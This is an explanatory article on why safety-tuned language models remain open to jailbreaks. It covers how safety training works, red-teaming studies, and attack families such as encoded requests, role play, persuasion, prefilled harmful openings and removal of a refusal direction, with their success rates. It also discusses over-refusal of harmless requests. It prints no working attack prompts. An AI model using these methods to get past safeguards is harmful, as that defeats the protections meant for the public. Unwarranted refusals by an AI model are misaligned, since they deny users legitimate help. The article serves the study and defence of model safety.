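# Jailbreaks of safety-tuned language models and the limits of safety finetuning and red teaming

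## What are safety finetuning, red teaming and jailbreaks?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Before releasing a model, a developer usually gives it extra training, called safety finetuning, so that it refuses harmful requests and answers safely. The developer also does red teaming, in which human or automated testers try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can find and fix its faults. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model, or the system around it, produce output that the developer's safeguards are meant to prevent.

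Jailbreaks have persisted through several generations of models. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests.

### From web text to chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting each next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes a large base model from Meta that was given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued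 with other politicians, legislation and fragments of web-page data. A model that had gone through the later stages answered in two sentences and stopped.

Instruction tuning comes next. Developers train the model on example conversations, each a request with a good answer, until it responds to requests instead of continuing them. In preference training, which follows, people or other models compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. When the comparisons come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety finetuning uses the same methods, but some of the example answers are refusals, and in some of the comparisons the safer answer is marked as better.

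Finetuning uses much less data than pretraining. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe others followed, Lambert gives about 10,000 example conversations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Recipes have since grown much longer. Developers now add large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and several recent models combine the skills of separately trained specialist models into one final model.

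### Why the harmful knowledge is already there

Pretraining does not sort text by how it could be used, so a model that learns to predict web text well also learns organic chemistry, virology, computer security and a good deal of abusive language. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attribute the toxicity of base models to how faithfully these models imitate their training data.

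A language model can repeat a passage that occurs only once in its training text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) put half a million questions to a chatbot built on DeepMind's pretrained model Gopher, with a written introduction placed before each conversation. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least thirteen consecutive words of its training text, and in 821 of those cases the passage occurred there only once.

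Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, so a developer can leave some hazardous text out of pretraining but cannot leave out all of biology. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best systems of 2025 scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. That skill helps a student work out why a culture failed, and it would also help someone trying to grow a pathogen.

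Safety finetuning therefore starts with a model that already has hazardous knowledge. Lambert describes the later stages of training as mostly drawing out abilities that the base model has, though he thinks this description fits less well as developers use more computing power on those stages. It still fits hazardous knowledge, because the model learns the dangerous material in pretraining and safety finetuning only has to keep the model from revealing it.

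### What preference training rewards

The usual objective fits on one line. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives it, with the notation slightly simplified, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

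The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is a prompt, and *D* is the collection of prompts from which training draws it.
- *y* is an answer that the model writes to *x*.
- *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training. For each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible answer.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- *π*<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed copy of the starting model, usually the one that came out of instruction tuning.
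- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of log *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) − log *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) over answers that the new model writes, and it is zero when the two models agree.
- *β* sets the price of moving. A large *β* keeps the model close to its start, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.
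- 𝔼 is the average over all these prompts and answers.

The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Without the penalty, training can push the language model towards odd answers that the reward model scores highly.

*D* is the important symbol for jailbreaks, because the average covers only the prompts in that collection. Suppose two models give identical answers to every prompt in *D*, but one of them writes out instructions for a nerve agent when given a strange phrasing that *D* does not contain. Both models get the same score. The penalty makes no difference, because training computes it on the same prompts. Rare disasters within *D* also have little effect on the average. A model that earned a reward of 1 on 9,999 prompts and −10 on one more would average 0.9989.

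So the objective rewards good behaviour on sampled prompts but does not guarantee it on others. Developers hope that a model which has learned to refuse thousands of harmful requests will generalise and refuse those that were not in its training. This hope is reasonable, since Lambert notes that RLHF carries over to new domains far better than instruction tuning does. But the model may still fail on unusual prompts, which ordinary users sometimes write by accident and attackers search for.

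### Refusal and its price

A developer could try to close the gaps by training the model to refuse more. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early open chatbot, reports the effects of adding safety data during training. As the amount of safety data increased, the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared and the average helpfulness score stayed fairly stable. But the model also refused more legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns. These false refusals were much more frequent on borderline but harmless prompts.

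Systems that score higher on safety generally seem to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two measures across 32 leading systems. This does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it suggests that many systems respond to surface features that harmful and harmless requests share. If a refusal depends on those features, changing them might avoid it.

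### How red teaming feeds back into training

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". In 2022 researchers ran the first large red-teaming studies of language models to find such oversights before the public did.

Perez and colleagues automated red teaming. One copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories, flagged the offensive answers. The half million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the questioner more effective, its success rate rose above 40%, but it repeatedly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. Based on the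 failures they found, the team proposed removing particular text from the training data, adding example dialogues in which a speaker declines a bad premise, and blocking certain phrases. They also warned that the method would not find every fault.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. A preference model trained on these choices learned to score harmlessness, and its scores supplied the reward in RLHF (*r* in the formula above).

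Models with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while plain models of the same sizes showed no such trend. Even so, many harmful answers remained. The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests, since about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of them. None of the workers tried to obtain malicious code, although the models had been trained on Python, and Anthropic staff found a successful type of attack that was missing from the collection. Ganguli and colleagues called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". Red teaming can increase the range of prompts on which a model behaves well, but it cannot cover every prompt that someone might write.

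### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a testable definition of a jailbreak. The attacker takes a prompt *P* that asks for a restricted behaviour, meaning something the developer has trained the model to avoid, and submits a modified prompt *P′*. The attack succeeds if the model's reply to *P′* is an on-topic response to *P*.

The definition separates jailbreaks from ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date or an invented court case, where a chatbot fails at its task. A jailbreak, as Wei and colleagues point out, brings out a capability that the model's training was supposed to restrain. What counts as a jailbreak also depends on the developer's policy. If the policy allows a general explanation of how nerve agents affect the body, a model that gives one has not been jailbroken, even if the reader has bad intentions. When a model answers a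 forbidden request that nobody has disguised, no jailbreak was needed, because its safeguards did not cover the request.

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, but in a prompt injection, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, the user is honest and a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, an assistant that manages someone's email might open a message containing instructions to forward private correspondence to a stranger. The two attacks can exploit similar weaknesses, but the victim of an injection is often the user.

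### Models, systems and access

A company that offers a commercial chatbot may protect it with safety classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs, outputs or internal signals and block what they classify as dangerous. It may also monitor for patterns of misuse and ban accounts. A jailbreak that works on the model alone can therefore fail against the deployed system, so a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

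The attacker's level of access to the model matters as much. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect and change the model's internals. Some services offer something in between, such as letting customers finetune a model that the company hosts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its attackers normally have white-box access. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove trained-in refusals from such models, users can switch off any accompanying classifiers, and the developer cannot patch a weakness in copies it no longer controls.

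### From curiosity to systematic fault

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users shared jailbreaks on social media, and developers updated their models in response. Research in 2023 made it hard to believe that such patches would eventually eliminate jailbreaks.

Carlini and colleagues showed that the best automated attacks on text often failed even when the researchers knew a working input existed, so surviving those attacks was no evidence that a model was robust. They also found that models that accept images were easy to attack through the image. Shortly afterwards, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson developed an automatic search that found a single piece of text which made models comply with many harmful requests. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they developed the attack with white-box access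 to open models, and it also worked as a black-box attack on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

Also in 2023, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming, which earlier safety training was meant to address. For every request, at least one attack succeeded. They concluded that jailbreaks are inherent to how developers currently train models. They proposed two causes, which are that safety goals compete with the model's other goals and that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining.

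## Why does a model trained to refuse still comply?

Most explanations of jailbreaks start from two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. The first, *competing objectives*, is the conflict between safety and a model's other goals. The second, *mismatched generalization*, is the narrow coverage of safety training.

### Competing objectives

Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, instruction tuning rewards doing what the user asks, and safety finetuning rewards refusing some requests. For most prompts, all three favour the same response. But an attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer to a harmful request, chosen so that an ordinary refusal would violate it. Refusing then means ignoring a harmless instruction, which training has penalised. Once the model has begun to answer, pretraining favours continuing, because text seldom changes direction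 abruptly.

Models tend to comply even when no one is attacking them. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five leading models on medical requests based on a false claim about equivalent drugs. Compliance reached 100% in some cases, although the models had the knowledge to recognise the requests as illogical. Better prompts and further finetuning made the models reject more of these requests without lowering their general test scores, so developers can reduce this tendency through training once they have noticed it.

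The RLHF objective shows how the conflict works. Let *c* be an answer that complies with prompt *x*, and *f* a refusal. If training maximised the objective perfectly, the finished model's odds of complying would be

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(f\mid x)}\;=\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f\mid x)}\;\cdot\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)-r(x,f)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of complying in the starting model, and the second is the effect of the reward. Suppose the starting model is 100 times more likely to comply than to refuse, and the reward cuts those odds by a factor of 10,000. The finished model then complies about once in a hundred tries. If rewording the request makes the starting model a million times more likely to comply than to refuse, and the reward gap stays the same, the finished model complies about 99 times in a hundred.

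Wei and colleagues make a similar point about InstructGPT. Its objective keeps the model close to its starting point and also rewards predicting pretraining text, so training trades safety off against both. They infer that larger models and more data will not remove the conflict. That seems right, but the formula does not show how easily a refusal breaks. A developer can widen the reward gap or lower *β*, though either change would probably make the model less helpful.

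### Mismatched generalization

The formula also holds only if the reward has shaped the model's behaviour on the given prompt. If the prompt is unlike anything in the safety data, the second factor may be missing, and the model may behave much as it did before safety finetuning.

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with encoded text. GPT-4 had learned a common encoding scheme during pretraining and could follow instructions written in it. Its safety training probably included few or no harmful requests in that form, so its refusals often did not carry over to encoded text. The same failure can occur with other languages, unusual output formats or any other skill that the safety data did not adequately cover.

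### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 requests from the developers' red teaming, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's collection. They also used a second set of 317 requests that GPT-4 had written and that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. The team did not look at this set until it had collected the results, so nobody could have tuned an attack to it.

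They tried 30 methods, including sending the requests unmodified, and labelled every output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table shows the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

| Requests and attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 requests, unmodified | 3% | 0% |
| 32 requests, most successful single attack | 94% | 84% |
| 32 requests, at least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% |
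| 317 requests, most successful single attack | 93% | 89% |
| 317 requests, at least one of the top three succeeds | 96% | 99% |

The most successful attacks exploited several weaknesses at once. On GPT-4, three simple attacks succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of the 32 requests when used separately, and on 56% when combined. Adding more elements raised this to 94%. On Claude, the last additions did not help (84% before, 81% after).

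Control versions of two attacks support the first cause. Each kept the original attack's structure but left out the part meant to conflict with refusing. The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other.

Claude's results also show that a fix for one kind of attack can leave a model vulnerable to others. Claude resisted every role-play attack, including one that succeeded against GPT-4 on 75% of the requests, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play. But it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play framing, and other kinds of attack still succeeded.

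Wei and colleagues did not score the answers in this experiment for accuracy. They could also confirm their explanation only indirectly, by using it to design attacks that worked, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private.

### Must a safeguard be as capable as the model?

Wei and colleagues concluded from these results that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. A filter that cannot decode a message cannot detect that it is dangerous, so a weak model screening for a strong one will miss whatever only the strong one can interpret. Wei and colleagues expected this gap to grow as models learned subtler forms of writing.

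The argument applies only to a filter that must interpret a message in order to block it. A filter could instead block anything it can't interpret. This would block some honest users' requests, but the filter could be much less capable than the model it protects. Parity between filter and model is therefore one way to get protection without many false refusals, and a developer willing to accept more of them can use a less capable filter.

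Parity between a model's safeguards and its abilities is also not enough to ensure refusal. A model's own refusals are the safeguard that most closely matches its abilities, yet GPT-4 answered the encoded requests, which shows that it understood them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) provides stronger evidence from open-weight models that were trained further on harmless mathematics, science and programming problems. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%, even though nobody attempted a jailbreak. The scoring set a low bar for harm, but that can't explain such a large increase.

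When asked to classify the same requests, three of the retrained models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Yet they complied, often after supplying an innocent motive that the user had never mentioned. When Yong and Bach included just 50 examples of safety reasoning in one such model's training, it refused over 95% of harmful requests. The model already understood harm well enough, but it needed training to act on that understanding.

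### Later tests of generalization

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) set out to test mismatched generalization directly by checking whether gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, would resist familiar attack elements in combination if it resisted them one at a time. They wrote 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm. The attack success rate, defined as the share of responses containing harmful content, rose from 14.3% with one element to 71.4% with three.

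These numbers are less precise than they look. They equal one-seventh and five-sevenths, and the results list them beside counts of one and five successful categories, so they may count categories rather than the 70 responses. Two of the elements together did as well as all three, and the published breakdown has a result for only one element used alone. The design also does not isolate mismatched generalization, because one element gives the request an educational purpose, which Shida and colleagues list as an example of competing objectives. They propose that the combination overloads the model's reasoning, but they did not measure this. The study does show that one small model mostly resisted an attack on a single weakness but failed when the attack combined that weakness with others.

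*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer support from a broader test. A language model rewrote harmful requests from an existing safety test in unfamiliar literary and scholarly styles while keeping their aims. Across 31 leading models, judges marked 3.84% of the answers to the original requests as unsafe, compared with 55.14% of the answers to the rewritten ones. Much of the good behaviour recorded in ordinary safety tests evidently depends on familiar phrasing.

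Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.73% of the rewritten requests, while several other developers' models exceeded 65%. The spread should be much smaller if current training methods made this weakness unavoidable at some fixed level. Three other language models judged the answers, and the harm categories include subjects such as election advice, where it is hard to decide which answers are unsafe. Galisai and colleagues also say that their rewrites exploit both causes, because each one gives the model an absorbing task as well as an unfamiliar text.

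Safety finetuning against some jailbreaks can make a model more vulnerable to others. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that finetuning on three kinds of unfinished harmful text increased vulnerability to most of the kinds left out. The proposed explanation is that stopping abruptly to refuse conflicts with the pretrained tendency to keep a text coherent. If so, competing objectives underlie this failure to generalise.

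### Ordinary social pressure

A jailbreak can be written in ordinary language. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of persuasion, including authority, liking and social proof. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, were asked for help making six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone without the persuasion. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied with 35.3% of requests without persuasion and 51.3% with it.

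The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped to make, so 35.3% does not estimate how often chatbots answer such questions in general. The finding is the 16-point difference. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Appeals to consistency with an earlier commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Flattery and similar appeals to liking raised it only from 19% to 26%. The effects depended heavily on wording. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes one test in which an appeal to shared identity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

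The same team's pilot on the older GPT-4o mini had found a rise from 33.4% to 72.1%. The new models seem harder to persuade, but the two rises are not directly comparable because the pilot included an easier request, to insult the user.

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works. Their best guess is that models learn from human text how people respond to experts, friends and past promises, and that preference training then rewards agreeable answers. This explanation is close to competing objectives. Mismatched generalization fits less naturally because the prompts were in plain English, although safety data may well contain few harmful requests made in a friendly or deferential setting. The models sometimes identified the persuasion attempt in their written reasoning, but persuasion still raised compliance overall.

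### Do larger models escape the problem?

Wei and colleagues thought that scale could make mismatched generalization worse, and their results include an example. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not read them, while the more capable GPT-4 complied with 34%. But scale also made some attacks less effective. The role-play attack succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4.

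Later findings are also mixed. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks that use a model's internal signals. The effect was weaker in GPT models, which the paper attributes to more thorough safety training.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that imitate human persuasion and trial and error. They removed the refusals from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. Success depended most on the capability gap between attacker and target, and it fell quickly once the target's general knowledge score passed the attacker's. This suggests that the defender has to keep up with the attacker, which is a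 different kind of parity from the one Wei and colleagues proposed.

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will find new models harder and harder to break. But attackers can use new models too, and the trend covers only one family of attacks. Within that family, knowledge scores closely predicted the robustness of most models, except for four early Llama models that were much more robust than predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety tuning, and later Llama models lost that advantage. A developer's safety work can evidently outweigh a difference in capability.

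Attackers also get more from a capable model when it fails. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured how much performance the models lost on ordinary tests. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, and Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

### Reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out what a user wants from a disguised request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method built on this. It faults earlier methods for making models respond instantly and infer the safety rules from labelled examples without seeing the rules themselves.

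Deliberative alignment teaches a model its safety rules directly. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, gives it the relevant rules alongside each training prompt, and collects answers whose reasoning refers to those rules. It then removes the rules from the prompts and finetunes the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the rules scores the answers.

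The resulting model, o1, resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's published example is a harmful request in a simple cipher, much like the inputs that had defeated GPT-4 in 2023. The ability to decode such messages had made GPT-4 vulnerable, but o1 decodes this one in its reasoning, which helps it identify the request as an attempt to get round the rules and refuse.

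In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi agreed that reasoning should catch most jailbreaks then in use, but pointed out that people had designed the test attacks for models that do not deliberate, and that new attacks would target the reasoning.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with one clearly correct response, such as arithmetic with misleading instructions planted in it, attack success usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In a separate trial, forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little change across the three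 settings in between.

An automated attacker seeking harmful information kept succeeding within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to how the answers were scored. The attacker removed any sign of bad intent from its requests, so a general answer might break no rule, but the grader still counted it as harmful. They may well be right, but real misuse often involves this kind of ambiguous request. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule to an unfamiliar case, but it cannot settle what an unclear rule requires.

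The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. If this holds widely, reasoning extends safety training to more inputs but does not replace it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) also found gains in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

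Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used a version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment method to train six small models on the written reasoning of stronger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. For many of the harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the model would have written before this training, which suggests that the models sometimes revert to their old behaviour. All six had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's own models.

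Tests of stronger models suggest that reasoning helps them resist jailbreaks, but only partly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* that most of nine leading reasoning models held up better under repeated pressure than ordinary chatbots, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers flagship models up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that higher reasoning settings generally make jailbreaks harder.

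### Where the explanation predicts and where it labels

The two-cause account has made some successful predictions. Wei and colleagues used it to design new attacks, which worked better than most of those in circulation and kept working on new requests. The account also implies that restating a harmful request in an unfamiliar style should weaken refusals, as Galisai and colleagues found three years later on models developed after 2023. It further implies that each new ability will create a weakness unless safety training keeps pace. Wei and colleagues guessed that a successor to GPT-4 would reliably follow a cipher that GPT-4 could not. o1 did so, and in OpenAI's example its safety training had kept pace.

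These predictions give the direction of each effect but not its size. The account does not predict that one unfamiliar style will succeed 37% of the time and another 65%, or that one developer's models will fail four times as often as another's.

Once a model has failed, it is almost too easy to explain the failure by competing objectives or mismatched generalization. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes one group of attacks mainly to mismatched generalization and another to competing objectives, but says both probably operate at once. The models that Yong and Bach studied failed on plain requests, with no unfamiliar wording and no pressure from the user. Training on mathematics could have strengthened the objective of completing tasks, but a similar explanation could probably be given for almost any failure.

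*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) uses training data to define these categories more exactly. Competing objectives covers the overlap between responses marked helpful and responses marked harmful. Mismatched generalization covers text that appears in pretraining but has no counterpart in the preference data. The paper adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, for kinds of harm with some examples in the preference data but too few, so small changes to an input can defeat the refusal. Attacks that use more than one weakness form a separate mixed class.

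The third category is useful because an automatic search can find text that defeats a refusal even on subjects that safety training has covered. But having too few examples differs only in degree from having none, and only the developer can count them. Predicting a failure from the categories would require measuring how far a prompt is from the safety data and how strongly each objective influences the model's answer. Developers seldom publish that data, so researchers have looked for signs of both measures inside open-weight models.

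## What does safety finetuning change inside the model?

Many researchers think that safety finetuning suppresses a model's harmful abilities without removing them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) traces this view to work on red teaming, model editing and interpretability, including a study that likened finetuning to putting a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. Researchers can test the view by checking how easily an ability comes back. A small change to the model or to the start of its answer should restore a suppressed ability almost intact, whereas a removed ability would have to be taught again, probably with a lot of data.

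### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked at which tokens (the words or word fragments that make up an answer) a safety-tuned model differs most from its base model. They used the KL divergence, the same measure as in the RLHF penalty, but computed it for one token at a time instead of a whole answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

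Here *v* runs over all possible next tokens, *P* gives the tuned model's probabilities and *Q* the base model's.

Suppose only two first tokens are possible after a harmful request, "Sorry" and "Sure". The tuned model gives them probabilities of 98% and 2%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16. Later in an answer that has begun to comply, the tuned model might split its probability 60 to 40 between two tokens where the base model splits it evenly, which gives a divergence of about 0.02. By this measure, finetuning has changed the probabilities for the first token about a hundred times as much as those for the later one.

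Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken model, and computed the divergence between the chat and base models at every position in those answers. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

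Shallow alignment can look very good in ordinary tests. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product,

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\cdot\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

where *h*<sub>1</sub> is the first token and *h*<sub>>1</sub> is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. A model that begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, but then finishes it nine times out of ten, will seem almost perfectly safe until something gets it past the first token.

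Base models already tend to continue a refusal once an answer begins with one. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues began its answer with an apologetic refusal. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety finetuning can therefore get most of its effect by making such openings likely, and the usual training data do little to change the model beyond that. People who write example refusals do not begin them with part of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes, and once the model has learned to open with refusals, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

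Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer to 42.1% of the requests when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and to 57.0% when the first forty were. It avoided a harmful answer in the remaining cases, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening tokens.

Qi and colleagues tested whether greater depth would help by finetuning this model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers so that it would stay useful. The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

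| Weakness tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begins harmfully, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begins harmfully, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically found attack text, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automatically found attack text, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling of tokens, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling of tokens, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

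The model lost little usefulness, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Training aimed only at depth helped against all three weaknesses, which is good evidence that shallowness contributes to each. But automatically found attack text still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, and Qi and colleagues expected that attackers might adapt to the new training.

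### A direction for refusal

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space corresponds to a pattern of activations, and a single number measures how strongly the pattern is present.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. The models rarely refused harmful requests when this direction was removed, and they refused harmless ones when it was added. One model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

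Removing this direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of common falsehoods fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because that test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are similar to topics models learn to refuse. This is some of the strongest evidence for suppression, since refusal can be removed while the models' other abilities remain almost unchanged.

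The direction does not explain all refusals, since Llama 2 models without it still refused most harmful requests when the prompt included Meta's standard safety instructions. Arditi and colleagues also leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger", and they warn that larger or proprietary models may differ.

The same study also examined one jailbreak, an automatically found piece of text added to a harmful request, in the smallest of the 13 models. The added text reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random text of the same length did not. The parts of the model that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful request to the added text. This connects the jailbreak to a change inside the model, but only for one text and one small model.

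### Several directions, and features that are not directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families have more than one direction that controls refusal. All the models contained "cones" of up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basic directions, with no negative weights. The directions in these cones also controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew.

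Two directions at right angles might still belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one could weaken the other in later layers, so they adopted a stricter test: suppressing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. They found several directions that met this test. Each new one had less effect than those before it, but clearly more than a random direction, and in one model their effects added up. Refusal therefore seems to have several partly separate mechanisms. The search used the same target answers every time, so it may have missed others.

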